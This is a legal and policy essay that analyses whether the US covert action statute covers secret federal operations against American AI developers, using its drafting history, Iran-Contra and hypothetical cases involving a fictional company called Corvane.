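# Why the US Covert Action Statute Would Not Reach Secret Government Moves Against AI Companies at Home

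## How the covert action statute works and where it came from

Under United States law, a covert action is a government effort to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while concealing the government's role. Examples include arming a foreign rebel movement through a front company and secretly paying a foreign newspaper. Since 1974, Congress has required the president to personally approve such operations and to tell some of its members about them. The current rules are in 50 U.S.C. § 3093, the covert action statute.

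Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest public AI models, are American companies. A secret federal move against one of them at home would mostly change conditions inside the United States. On the ordinary reading of the statute's definition of covert action, such a move would not require the president's signed approval or notice to Congress, although the same move against a foreign company would require both. Lawyers disagree about how much other law covers such domestic moves, and about whether a lack of applicable law would mean they are prohibited or only unregulated.

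### The finding

The process starts with a finding, the president's written determination that a covert action should go ahead. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must conclude that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A president who wanted to slow an American company's research for domestic reasons would struggle to name a foreign policy objective. Naming one would not be hard if the president feared that a rival state was about to steal the research.

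If an emergency leaves no time to draft a finding, the White House must record the decision when the president makes it and turn that record into a written finding within 48 hours. Outside this exception, a finding cannot cover anything that has already happened. The finding must list every department or agency that will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it, and state whether the plan relies on third parties outside the government's control. The CIA usually does the work, but the president may pick another agency, whose staff must follow either the CIA's rules or their own agency's written rules. Under § 3094(c), no agency may spend money on a covert action until the finding exists.

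A finding also may not authorize an act that would violate the Constitution or any federal statute. The rule does not mention foreign law, and the system could hardly work if it did, since breaking into an office in a foreign capital is a crime there. In the United States, a comparable break-in is subject to American criminal law and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, and a finding cannot exempt it from either. A president who signed one for a domestic operation would only create a written record of it.

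### Notice to Congress

After approving a finding, the president must report it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, which oversee the spy agencies. The U.S. Code provides a default reporting procedure and two exceptions.

| Route | When the president may use it | Who hears, and when | What the president owes besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notice | By default | Both committees, in writing, before the operation starts | Nothing further |
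| Gang of Eight notice | When limiting access is essential because of extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests | The chairs and ranking minority members of both committees and the four party leaders of the House and Senate, before the operation starts | Written reasons, a general description for the other committee members and, within 180 days, either full access or a fresh statement of reasons |
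| Late notice | No stated test | Both full committees, "in a timely fashion" | Reasons for not giving prior notice |

Whichever reporting route the president uses, the chair of each committee receives a copy of the signed finding. The agencies must then keep the committees informed as the operation proceeds, including about failures. They must also hand over material the committees request, such as the legal basis, with some allowance for protecting sources and methods. The committees must receive separate written notice of a significant change of plan or a significant new undertaking under an existing finding. In judging significance, the president must weigh factors such as the risk to life, the cost and the likely diplomatic damage from a leak.

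The Gang of Eight route has drawn the most criticism. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) reports critics' complaints that members who receive these briefings cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Defenders answer that the route protects the most delicate operations while keeping Congress involved, and that a worried member can still go directly to the president. The lawmakers who agreed on the 1991 text wanted presidents to reserve the route for operations of extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life. It is hard to tell whether presidents have done so because the record of compliance is unclear.

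Congress has no vote on a covert action at any stage. In 1980, the Congressional Research Service recounts, Senator Howard Baker secured a clause saying that committee approval is not a condition for going ahead. Members can object in private, and they have some control over money. The CIA generally pays for the start of a covert action from a contingency reserve that Congress refills each year, so the committees can refuse to replace money spent on an operation they oppose. Members can use either kind of influence only if they know about the operation, so the scope of the reporting duty matters more than its modest terms suggest.

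### From Hughes-Ryan to the 1991 act

For most of the early Cold War, Congress preferred not to know the details of the CIA's covert work. Conner (1993), in *Intelligence Oversight*, repeats the story that Senator Allen Ellender, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the CIA's budget, avoided its details for fear of talking in his sleep. The CIA's authority for covert action rested on a clause in the National Security Act of 1947 about "other functions and duties". Clark Clifford, who helped draft the clause, later testified that the drafters did not name covert action because advertising it would have hurt the country. When President Eisenhower authorized the CIA to organize the overthrow of Iran's government in 1953, no law required him to tell Congress.

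DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, attributes the end of this arrangement to public anger over the CIA's secret programs in Southeast Asia and its surveillance of antiwar activists in the United States. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which President Ford signed on December 30, 1974, barred spending by or for the CIA on "operations in foreign countries", other than pure intelligence gathering, until the president found each operation important to national security and reported it to the appropriate committees of Congress. The amendment did not address the domestic surveillance.

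The Senate and the House created their permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after a year of investigations into the agencies. President Carter later sent a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling either committee beforehand. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that a president worried about leaks could at least tell a handful of members. Section 407 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) then established the Gang of Eight procedure. It also cut the number of committees receiving covert action reports from eight to two, and required every agency, not just the CIA, to keep those two informed of its intelligence activities. The finding requirement was largely unchanged and still applied to CIA operations in foreign countries.

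President Reagan extended the finding requirement to other agencies in 1981, but he did so by executive order, which in Conner's view left an opening for abuse. Officials used that opening in the Iran-Contra affair. In the summer and autumn of 1985, American officials arranged for missiles to reach Iran through Israel, hoping to free hostages in Lebanon. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, testified that Reagan had approved the shipments orally; Reagan later testified that he did not remember doing so. When the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, learned of the shipments that November, he refused further help without a finding. Agency lawyers drafted one, and Reagan signed it on December 5. It approved shipments that had already taken place and directed the CIA not to inform Congress. Meanwhile, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign policy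 and defense, diverted money from the arms sales to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whose military funding Congress had cut off. Congress received notice of the findings only after the story broke in November 1986.

Reagan responded with a 1987 directive that required written findings and banned retroactive ones. A later president could have revoked it without Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* points out, and Congress wanted a statute. In 1988 the Senate passed a bill with a 48-hour deadline for late notice, but the House never took it up. In 1990 both chambers passed a version without the deadline, but President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it, mainly because it would have counted asking a foreign government or private citizen to conduct a covert action as a covert action itself. Congress dropped that clause, and Bush signed the revised act on August 14,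 1991.

Much of the 1991 act appears to respond to specific problems in the Iran-Contra affair. It requires written findings because Reagan had given approval orally, and it bans retroactive approval because of the December 1985 finding. A finding must name every participating agency because the National Security Council took part in the affair, and it must disclose third parties because Israel did too. The act also defined covert action in statute for the first time. According to the Congressional Research Service, the lawmakers who settled the text meant the definition to clarify the existing understanding, not to go beyond it. They were fixing a process for foreign operations and kept it limited to those operations.

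The negotiators left an old dispute over "timely fashion" unresolved, and the statute still sets no specific time limit. Most of them took the phrase to mean a few days, but Conner records that they conceded their reading could not bind a president whom the Constitution allowed to wait longer.

### Covert and clandestine

"Covert" and "clandestine" have different meanings, though people often use them as synonyms. In a covert action, the government hides its sponsorship, but the effects may be public. People may see that a strike has happened or that a newspaper has changed its editorial line without knowing who paid for it. In a clandestine activity, the government hides the operation itself, such as a cable tap that is useful only while the cable's owner doesn't suspect it. No statute gives a general definition of clandestine activity, but the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action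 and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes it as a method in which both the activity and American sponsorship stay secret.

The label matters because a clandestine activity, unlike covert action, needs no finding, though DeVine notes that it may still require some notice to Congress. James Clapper, when he was the Pentagon's intelligence chief, told senators that, as a rule of thumb, clandestine work is passive and gathers information, whereas covert action is active and tries to change how a target behaves. This rule works well enough for a listening post but less well inside a computer network, where the access that lets an intruder copy a file will often also let them alter or erase it.

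### AI developers as security targets

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models. Training means running huge amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the program performs well. This happens in data centers, which are buildings that hold many thousands of specialized chips and the power and cooling they need. The weights are stored as files. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's consent, and changing them changes what the model does.

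Governments now treat the leading models as security assets, largely because the models can attack computer systems. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and no active defenders. Four days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, the companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and are withholding the methods. The US government had already used trade law to issue an export order in June, and in October the president set up an AI task force under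 the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

### Three test cases

A hypothetical example makes the legal questions easier to follow. In this one, an AI developer called Corvane has offices in Denver and a data center outside Tulsa, and it has just trained a model that can break into well-defended networks.

In the secret entry case, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, believes that a foreign spy service is close to stealing Corvane's model. Without telling Corvane, the agency's operators enter the company's network, copy the weights, and alter the originals so that the model fails at intrusion tasks. Corvane's engineers notice the model's poor performance and blame their training run.

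In the secret order case, the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on commercial technology, sends Corvane's chief executive a private letter with instructions to withdraw the model and keep quiet about the reason. The case involves no intrusion. Corvane knows who is acting against it, but its customers, investors and the public do not.

In the disguised pressure case, the CIA works through intermediaries, and the results look to Corvane like a run of bad luck. The local utility postpones a new power line to the data center, a chip distributor runs out of stock, a bank withdraws a loan, and unflattering stories about Corvane's finances appear in the trade press.

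If Corvane were a foreign company in a foreign city, the disguised pressure case would be a familiar kind of covert action. The president would have to sign a finding that named the CIA, identified a foreign policy objective and stated whether outsiders such as the utility or the bank would take part. Unless the president withheld prior notice altogether, at least eight members of Congress would know before anyone called the utility. But the data center is outside Tulsa, so whether any of these duties applies depends on what "abroad" means in the statute's definition of covert action.

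## The reading that the statute stops at action aimed abroad

Section 3093(e) defines covert action, with four exclusions, as a United States government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" in which the government intends to keep its role from public view. On the ordinary reading, "abroad" describes where the conditions are. A secret operation meant only to change conditions inside the United States is therefore not a covert action, even if the government hides its role.

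The case for this reading starts with the text, and two congressional documents from the summer of 1991 support it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) is the fullest official explanation of the definition. U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991) is the report of the conferees, the House and Senate negotiators who settled the final wording. Neither document is law. The Senate committee was explaining a June draft, so its comments deserve less weight where the conferees later changed the words.

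### The elements of the definition

The definition applies to the whole government, so the Commerce Department or the Army, like the CIA, could conduct a covert action. The conferees wanted lawyers to examine each agency's part in an operation separately. Their example was a military operation that is not a covert action, although the CIA's hidden support for it might be one.

The words "to influence" refer to a purpose. If the government disabled Corvane's model for domestic reasons and a hospital in Toronto lost access to it, conditions abroad would change, but the government would not have acted in order to change them. But officials could not settle the question by writing down a domestic purpose. The Senate committee called the "objective features of the activity" the controlling test, which suggests that what an operation is plainly designed to do matters more than the purpose officials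 state.

"Political, economic, or military conditions" would cover nearly every operation a government would want to hide, but the word "abroad" narrows the definition. Hughes-Ryan had covered CIA operations "in foreign countries", so its reach depended on where the CIA acted, while the 1991 definition depends on where the conditions are. A CIA officer who telephones Corvane's bank from London to damage the company in Denver is acting abroad, but the call falls outside the definition because the conditions the officer wants to change are at home. An act at home meant to change conditions abroad is a harder case and has its own competing reading.

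The drafting history mostly supports the ordinary reading. The Senate committee described the definition as covering influence on conditions "overseas" and listed activities already understood to be covert action, including paramilitary operations, propaganda, political action and election support. The committee and the conferees meant to preserve that understanding. In the debate printed in the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act* (1991), the committee's chairman, Senator David Boren, said that until then practice, not statute, had determined what counted as a covert action. Extending the definition to purely domestic operations would therefore require evidence that officials before 1991 treated such operations as covert actions. Five years after the act, the Congressional Research Service still described covert actions as almost inevitably intruding on another country's internal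 affairs.

The Senate committee wrote in its report that the core definition "should be interpreted broadly", but its explanation assumes an operation abroad and gives little reason to include domestic ones. The committee's example was a phrase it had left out of the definition. President Reagan's Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, had defined covert actions as activities "in support of national foreign policy objectives abroad", as Conner quotes it. The committee dropped the phrase because American foreign policy interests are so wide that almost any covert operation abroad would serve one of them.

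The last element is that the government, when it acts, intends to hide its role. An operation that it keeps secret until the work is done and then acknowledges is not a covert action. Neither is an operation that it lies about, provided it admits that the operation is its own. The conferees applied this point to military deception, such as misleading an adversary about what American forces can do.

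### The foreign policy objective

The requirement that a finding support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" is a condition for approving a covert action, not part of the definition of one. House and Senate conferees added the word "identifiable" to the 1990 version of the bill to prevent vague or speculative objectives, as they explained in their report. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence kept the word in 1991 for the same reason. It wanted officials to work out the foreign policy interest beforehand rather than contrive one afterward.

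Because the two tests are separate, a foreign policy reason does not by itself make a domestic act a covert action. The president might want to slow Corvane down to keep a promise to an ally. That is a foreign policy objective, but the conditions the government is trying to change are in Colorado and Oklahoma.

The statute would also work poorly if it covered purely domestic operations, because a president with only domestic reasons could never honestly make the required finding. The president would have to abandon the operation or invent a foreign objective, which is what the committee was trying to prevent. Congress could have prohibited domestic operations indirectly like this, but nothing in either 1991 report suggests that it did.

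### The four exclusions

The exclusions come after the words "but does not include", so they remove activities that the definition would otherwise cover. A purely domestic act is outside the definition because it is not meant to influence conditions abroad, and a lawyer who reaches that conclusion does not need to consider the exclusions. A hidden CIA campaign against an American bank, for example, would not be a covert action merely because it is not diplomacy, law enforcement or intelligence gathering.

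The statute groups the excluded activities in four numbered paragraphs, and the Senate committee's report gives examples for most of them. Several of the exclusions cover only "traditional" activities, which the committee took to mean customary practice. An agency would not need an exact precedent for every counterintelligence technique, but it would have to keep to the customary purpose.

| Paragraph and activity | What it covers | Where it stops |
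|---|---|---|
| (1) Acquiring intelligence | Collection, including work with foreign services that has incidental effects | Operations designed to avoid the covert action rules |
| (1) Traditional counterintelligence | Running double agents, exposing a hostile service's agents | Attempts to cause major changes in another country's policies |
| (1) Traditional operational security | Camouflage, disguised movements and secure communications for government programs | No example given |
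| (1) Administrative activities | Pay, housing and benefits for government employees | Support for anyone else |
| (2) Traditional diplomacy | Messages and negotiations, including through private citizens | The secret arms sales to Iran |
| (2) Traditional military activities | Operations under a US commander in expected or ongoing hostilities, if the government will acknowledge the overall operation | Unidentifiable troops on a mission the government never means to acknowledge |
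| (3) Traditional law enforcement | Arrests abroad, or destroying drug supplies with the host country's consent | Disrupting criminals abroad without that consent and by means the law does not sanction |
| (2), (3) and (4) Routine support | Lending equipment, carrying diplomatic messages, providing a safe house | A separate effort to influence events overseas covertly |

The intelligence exclusion became looser in 1991. Hughes-Ryan had exempted CIA operations only if their sole purpose was to gather necessary intelligence, while the new test is whether gathering intelligence is the "primary purpose". According to the committee, neither the CIA nor Congress had applied the stricter test, since cooperation with foreign services often has side effects. The looser test could matter in a computer break-in, where an agency might copy a file and make a small change to it in the same intrusion. The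 committee anticipated this kind of argument and wrote that it was not offering a way to design operations around the covert action rules.

An agency worried about the theft of model weights would probably rely on the counterintelligence exclusion first. The committee took its description of the purpose of counterintelligence from the executive order, which includes protection against espionage and sabotage on behalf of foreign powers. An agency may feed a rival false information about specific American military capabilities, even if the rival changes its military plans as a result. The two 1991 reports set slightly different limits. The Senate committee thought an operation went too far if it aimed at major changes in a foreign power's foreign policies, or at provoking responses with significant political consequences. The conferees referred instead to national defense policies and significant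 military responses, which seems to leave counterintelligence officers more room. Neither report gives an example of an agency damaging the property of an innocent American company.

The military exclusion depends heavily on who is in command. The conferees excluded activities by military personnel, even unacknowledged ones, if a US commander directs them, the activities relate to hostilities that are under way or for which the national leadership has approved planning, and the US role in the overall operation is or will be public. For earlier preparations, lawyers have to ask whether the work is routine support. The Senate committee counted hiding weapons and renting property from unsuspecting owners as routine, but not secretly recruiting foreign nationals to help an invasion.

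Disagreement over these lines continued. Bush (1991), in *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991*, called the definition unnecessary and said that in judging military activities he would keep in mind the "historic missions of the Armed Forces", including influencing foreign capabilities. The Congressional Research Service later reported claims that some of the Pentagon's counterterrorism intelligence work after the September 11, 2001 attacks may meet the definition of covert action. For computer operations, Congress has since enlarged the military exclusion through 10 U.S.C. § 394.

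The committee wrote that a law enforcement agency's involvement does not by itself bring an activity within the law enforcement exclusion, and its examples all concern work with a foreign element. Intelligence agencies may lend such an agency equipment, train its staff to use it or pass on information. They may not use that support as cover for their own covert influence campaign, a practice the committee called a "backdoor".

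The wording of paragraph (4) also supports the ordinary reading. It excludes routine support for the overt activities of other American agencies "abroad", but the statute has no matching general exclusion for such support at home, where federal agencies help one another all the time. If the core definition had reached domestic activities, the drafters would have had good reason to add such an exclusion. The argument is only suggestive, because little of that everyday help would meet the other elements of the definition anyway.

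### The ban on influencing American politics

Section 3093(f) forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The U.S. Code gives "covert action" the same meaning throughout the subchapter, so the ban applies only to operations meant to influence conditions abroad. It does not cover secret operations meant to influence only domestic conditions, though it might seem to when read alone.

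The ban still has a purpose under this reading, because an operation can have two aims. The CIA might plant a false story in a foreign newspaper to weaken that country's government and also to persuade Americans, once their own papers repeat it, to support a war. The first aim makes the operation a covert action, and the second makes it illegal. If the CIA wanted only to affect foreign readers, American coverage of the story would not violate the ban. The Senate committee accepted that domestic media may report on activities meant to have their effect abroad.

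The committee also wrote that the ban applies whether the government uses events inside or outside the United States to influence American politics. This shows that the drafters could imagine part of a covert action taking place at home, but it does not remove the need for a foreign aim.

The ban came from Executive Order 12333, where it was part of the definition of covert action. Under the order, an operation intended to sway American opinion did not count as a covert action. Congress made the ban a separate prohibition, so an operation intended to influence both conditions abroad and American opinion now counts as a covert action that no presidential finding can authorize. Boren told the Senate that the change would turn a presidential rule into law.

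Section 3093(f) imposes no reporting duty. The reporting duties elsewhere in § 3093 apply to findings and covert actions. A purely domestic influence campaign is not a covert action, so neither those duties nor the ban in § 3093(f) applies to it. Any duty to tell Congress about such a campaign would have to come from the separate section of the same law on reporting illegal intelligence activities, or from another statute.

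### The 1990 veto and the use of intermediaries

Governments often ask others to carry out operations they want to hide. In 1990 the House and Senate conferees tried to address this by adding a sentence to the definition of covert action so that it included asking an outsider to carry one out. According to their conference report, the sentence was meant to stop officials from using outsiders to bypass presidential approval and the intelligence committees.

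Both chambers passed the bill by voice vote after the administration indicated that the president would sign it. On November 29 the chairs of the two committees wrote to reassure President George H. W. Bush that the sentence would not cover preliminary talks to find out whether a foreign government was willing to help. He withheld his signature the next day. Because Congress had adjourned, the bill died by pocket veto. Conner records that no president had vetoed an intelligence authorization bill before. A senior congressional aide blamed the committees for misjudging the risk after so many earlier veto threats had not been carried out.

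Bush (1990), in *Memorandum of Disapproval for the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991*, objected that nobody could tell which conversations would count as requests. He argued that diplomats might avoid sensitive discussions and that foreign governments might refuse to have them. He added that his administration's policy was still not to ask third parties to do what Executive Order 12333 forbade the intelligence services to do themselves. A later president could change that policy without Congress.

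The Senate then tried a narrower draft in June 1991, which covered third parties acting on behalf of the United States and under its control. The committee considered this test met if American personnel running the operation directed and assisted the third party, or if the government provided significant money or equipment for the operation. The administration wanted these to be the only situations that counted. Boren thought there could be others, and the Senate did not settle the question.

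The enacted definition leaves out both the 1990 sentence and the June formula, and refers only to activities "of the United States Government". When Bush signed the act, he welcomed the omission of "any suggestion" that a request to a third party could be a covert action. But other parts of § 3093 do cover intermediaries. The section requires a finding to disclose the use of third parties, and it obliges agencies to keep the committees informed of covert actions that others carry out for them.

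Together, these provisions suggest that the government cannot escape the statute by paying or directing someone else to run its operation. But if it only makes a request or hints at one, and a company or foreign service acts with its own money and under its own control, the government has a good argument that the conversation was the only activity of the United States. The argument is strong because Congress tried to cover requests and then gave up. Many cases between these two are uncertain, such as a request to a company that depends on federal contracts.

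The veto changed less for American AI developers than it may appear. The 1990 sentence covered requests "to conduct a covert action", so the requested operation would still have had to influence conditions abroad. Even if Bush had signed the bill, a private request to cut off a data center in Oklahoma for purely domestic reasons would have fallen outside the definition.

### The three test cases

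In the secret entry case, the National Security Agency copies Corvane's weights and alters the originals. The copying looks like intelligence collection, though it is debatable whether the company's own technology counts as "intelligence". The alteration is closer to covert action because it is an attempt to change how something works. On the ordinary reading, it still does not meet the statute's "abroad" requirement, because the agency is changing an American company's product in Tulsa.

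This is the hardest of the three cases for the ordinary reading. The agency acted because it feared a foreign spy service, and its sabotage means, among other things, that a thief would get a weaker model. A critic could call this influence on military conditions abroad. Defenders of the reading can reply that the agency is preventing a foreign power from gaining a new capability, which leaves conditions abroad as they were. If that reply failed, the government would turn to the counterintelligence exclusion. The agency's purpose of guarding against espionage would fit, but the government would have difficulty showing that secretly damaging the victim's property is customary practice.

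In the secret order case, the Commerce Department privately tells Corvane to withdraw its model. Corvane knows who sent the letter, but the definition concerns what is apparent or acknowledged "publicly", so the official role could still count as hidden. If the department plans to announce the order once the model is offline, the case falls outside the definition for that reason alone. The exclusion for "administrative activities" would not help the department, because the committee used the phrase for matters such as pay and housing. If the department's aim was domestic, it would not need an exclusion, even though foreign customers would also lose the model as a side effect. If the aim was to keep the model out of foreign hands, that loss would be the purpose of the order, and the ordinary reading would be much harder to apply.

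The disguised pressure case meets every element of the definition except the foreign aim. The CIA is part of the government, it is trying to influence economic conditions, and it is hiding its role. If the operation were aimed abroad, the use of intermediaries would matter, because paying the chip distributor to hold back stock would probably make the shortage a government activity, while merely asking the utility to postpone a power line might not make the delay one. Since the campaign is aimed at Corvane's business in the United States, neither act needs a finding.

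If the CIA planted the unflattering stories in the trade press partly to weaken a foreign government that had invested in Corvane, the campaign could be a covert action, and § 3093(f) would forbid it if the agency also meant to influence American media or opinion. If the agency sought only to influence American readers, § 3093(f) would not apply. This is the reading's strangest result, and critics can fairly say that Congress is unlikely to have wanted the more purely domestic campaign to escape the ban. The best answer is that Congress wrote the ban to limit foreign operations and left domestic ones to other law, but the strength of that answer depends on how well other law restrains them.

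## The reading that some secret acts inside the United States are covered

The ordinary reading leaves out operations whose only aim is domestic. The harder case is an agency that acts in Tulsa to change something in a foreign country. The foreign-aim reading treats this as a covert action, because "abroad" describes the conditions the government wants to influence and doesn't limit where its officers work or whose property they damage. Under that reading, the president would need a finding and the intelligence committees would need notice, even if every step took place in Oklahoma and the only direct victim was American.

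A lawyer who rejects this reading has to argue that a covert action must take place in a foreign country, or at least have a foreign target. The Senate committee's 1991 report offers some support by referring in passing to a "covert operation abroad", but the statute's text offers little, because Congress dropped the Hughes-Ryan wording that depended on where the CIA acted.

### The 1981 change to the executive order

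The best evidence for the foreign-aim reading is a change in wording made ten years before the statute. President Carter's 1978 order on intelligence called covert action "special activities" and defined these as activities "conducted abroad in support of national foreign policy objectives". Reagan's order moved "abroad" to the end, making the phrase "conducted in support of national foreign policy objectives abroad".

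The Reagan Library holds a side-by-side comparison of Carter's order and the Reagan draft, in which officials explained each change. They wrote that the new definition was no longer limited to activities abroad and that it "permits special activities in the United States" in support of foreign policy objectives abroad. For that reason, they added an exclusion for anything intended to influence American politics, opinion, policies or media. The final order kept both changes, as the definition quoted by the Congressional Research Service shows. The exclusion later became § 3093(f), so the ban began as a safeguard on operations inside the United States.

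The argument for applying this explanation to the 1991 statute rests on the text and the drafting history, and it is not a settled position. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted the new definition to preserve existing practice, including practice under the executive order. If officials had counted foreign-aimed operations inside the United States since 1981, the statute should count them too. Reagan's White House also issued a directive that set procedures for presidential approval of all special activities, as the order defined them. A smaller piece of evidence is the committee's statement that the exclusion for administrative activities would cover paying and supporting personnel "overseas and in the United States". If the drafters had thought the definition covered only acts abroad, they would have had little reason to mention support at home.

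The CIA kept the 1981 understanding after the statute passed. In rules that the attorney general approved for its work inside the United States, the CIA (2005) listed special activities "in support of national foreign policy objectives abroad" among its responsibilities, provided the president approved them. The same rules barred the agency from conducting electronic surveillance there and, with a narrow exception, from searching property without consent.

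The comparison and the CIA's rules are good evidence that the place of the act does not matter, but much weaker evidence that the nationality of the immediate target does not matter either. The comparison is undated, names no author and explains an executive order, not an act of Congress. The officials may also have been thinking only of operations based in the United States with foreign targets, such as wiring money from Virginia to a foreign political party or recruiting an exile in Miami. Neither source mentions secretly damaging an American company. Still, the statute's wording gives no reason to treat place and nationality differently.

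Public records of actual practice are little help. *New Docs Raise Questions About CIA Spying Here at Home* (Gorski, 2015) describes annual reports to Congress that the CIA released after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for them. The reports open with a heading about intelligence activities "Within the United States", followed by dozens of fully redacted pages. Those pages could describe routine interviews with travelers or something far more aggressive.

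### The National Student Association

In one well-known case, the CIA used an American organization for foreign aims. From the early 1950s, it secretly paid for much of the international work of the US National Student Association, a federation of college student governments, through foundations that hid the source of the money. The CIA wanted Americans to compete with Soviet-backed groups at international student meetings. Some of the association's senior officers knew about the arrangement, but most members did not. *Ramparts* magazine exposed it in 1967. President Johnson then accepted a review panel's recommendation that federal agencies stop covertly supporting American educational and voluntary organizations.

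The case shows why the location of an act is a poor test of whether the statute covers it. The CIA could give the money to Americans in Washington and still be trying to change political conditions overseas. If a covert action had to take place abroad, officials could avoid a finding by keeping their own part of such an operation at home. That would be odd, because political action against Soviet influence was part of the CIA's standard covert work.

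The case is a weak precedent, though. The funding ended seven years before Hughes-Ryan, when no law required a finding, so nobody had to decide whether the operation needed one. Johnson had also ended the practice long before Congress sought to preserve existing understandings in 1991. And the CIA needed the association to flourish, whereas in the secret entry case the agency damages Corvane's product, so the precedent can show only that an American organization may be the instrument of a covert action, not that it may be the victim of one.

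If the CIA tried the same thing today, it would be bound by its own rules as well as the statute. Its 2017 procedures, *Central Intelligence Agency Intelligence Activities*, forbid undisclosed participation in an American organization to influence it. The exception is for groups that the CIA reasonably believes are acting for a foreign power and that are made up mainly of people who are not "U.S. persons" (a category that includes citizens and permanent residents). The agency therefore could not place an undeclared employee inside Corvane to slow its research. But participation counts as disclosed if an official with authority to act for the organization knows about the CIA connection. Some of the student association's senior officers did know, so the ban might not stop a close copy of the original arrangement.

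### One operation, three sets of reasons

In a variant of the secret entry case, the National Security Agency copies nothing and only degrades Corvane's model. The table applies the foreign-aim reading to this variant. The agency takes the same technical steps in every column, but for different reasons.

| Test | To deny the model to a foreign military | To stop its release to Americans | For both reasons |
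|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to influence conditions abroad | Yes | No | Yes, in part |
| Foreign policy objective | Easy to identify | None | Only for the foreign aim |
| Exclusions | Counterintelligence, if the threat is theft | Not needed | Counterintelligence, for the foreign aim at most |
| § 3093(f) | Does not forbid it | Does not apply | Forbids it if the agency also wants to sway American politics or opinion |
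| Consequence | Finding and notice | Neither | Finding and notice, unless § 3093(f) forbids it |

If the foreign military already uses Corvane's model through accounts held by front companies, degrading the model takes a capability away from it, which is influence on military conditions abroad. If it is only planning to steal the model, the argument that the agency leaves conditions abroad as they were is not very convincing, because secretly paying to keep a friendly party in office is obviously covert action even though its purpose is to prevent change.

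The president could easily name a foreign policy objective, such as limiting that military's ability to attack allied networks. It would be harder to show that sabotage was necessary if Corvane could close the accounts at the government's request. But under the U.S. Code, the president decides whether it is necessary.

Whether the counterintelligence exclusion applies depends on how the foreign military gets the model. The exclusion fits best if the military steals it, though sabotaging the victim of the theft is still hard to call traditional counterintelligence. A foreign military that pays for access under a false name may be breaking Corvane's terms of service, but it is not necessarily spying. The intelligence exclusion does not fit either, because the alteration is not meant to gather intelligence.

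A finding could not override a federal statute that forbids the break-in. The Senate committee acknowledged that some statutes do not apply to the CIA by their own terms, and that others might not apply because the agency lacked the criminal intent they require. It added that any such case deserved intense scrutiny. In practice, the foreign-aim reading could help Corvane because officials would have to take the plan to the president and the committees, and someone there might object that it was illegal.

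If the agency only wants to stop Americans from getting the model, perhaps because it fears a wave of ransomware, the operation is not a covert action under either reading.

Mixed motives are harder to judge because the statute does not specify how large the foreign aim must be. Congress put the words "primary purpose" in the exclusion for acquiring intelligence but not in the core definition, so a real foreign aim is arguably enough even if it is secondary. The committee's instruction to read the definition broadly supports this reading. A skeptic can answer that "to influence" naturally refers to the main point of an activity, and that a passing mention of China in a memo should not turn a domestic operation into a covert action. A sensible middle position would require the foreign aim to have affected the decision to act or how the agency acted, but the statute does not set that threshold.

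The ban in § 3093(f) also has no primary-purpose test. Keeping a product off the American market is not, by itself, an attempt to influence political processes, public opinion, policies or media. It becomes one if the agency also hopes senators will drop an AI bill because the model disappoints them. The ban would then forbid the operation, because its foreign aim makes it a covert action. An official who wants to go ahead therefore has an incentive to leave the foreign aim out of the file.

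### Foreign customers, data centers, owners and staff

Large AI developers usually do business in more than one country. Suppose that, besides the Toronto hospital, Corvane has a data center near Dublin, a foreign state investment fund as a shareholder, and many foreign citizens on its research staff. Almost anything the government did to the company would then have some effect abroad. Critics of the foreign-aim reading can object that it would make every secret move against Corvane a covert action and remove the distinction between foreign and domestic operations.

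The definition depends on intent, so it does not cover side effects like the Toronto hospital's loss, even if the agency foresees them. Similarly, a surgeon knows that an operation will leave a scar but does not operate to produce one. The word "conditions" may also limit the definition, since it suggests something larger than one customer's inconvenience.

However, officials can easily misdescribe their intent, since those who plan an operation also write the memo explaining it. The committee's test of "objective features" helps check their stated intent. If the agency degrades the model only for foreign accounts, it will struggle to claim a domestic purpose. If foreign customers have used the model for a year and the agency sabotages it a week before its American launch, the claim that the sabotage was aimed at foreign armies is hard to believe.

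The Dublin data center's location does not determine whether an operation has a foreign aim. An agency that breaks in through Dublin only to reach the files in Tulsa has acted abroad, but it may have no foreign aim. If it disables the Dublin servers to cut off a European defense ministry, its aim is foreign, even if it sends the command from Maryland.

The definition of covert action mentions neither ownership nor nationality, so they matter mainly as evidence of purpose. Under Reagan's draft order, a company incorporated in the United States counted as a U.S. person unless a foreign government directed and controlled it, so a minority stake would not have changed Corvane's status. But if the agency wanted to ruin the investment fund's holding to weaken the government behind the fund, it would be trying to influence economic conditions abroad. Driving a foreign researcher out of Corvane could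 also be aimed abroad if the agency wanted to disrupt a project in her home country, but not if it only wanted to slow Corvane.

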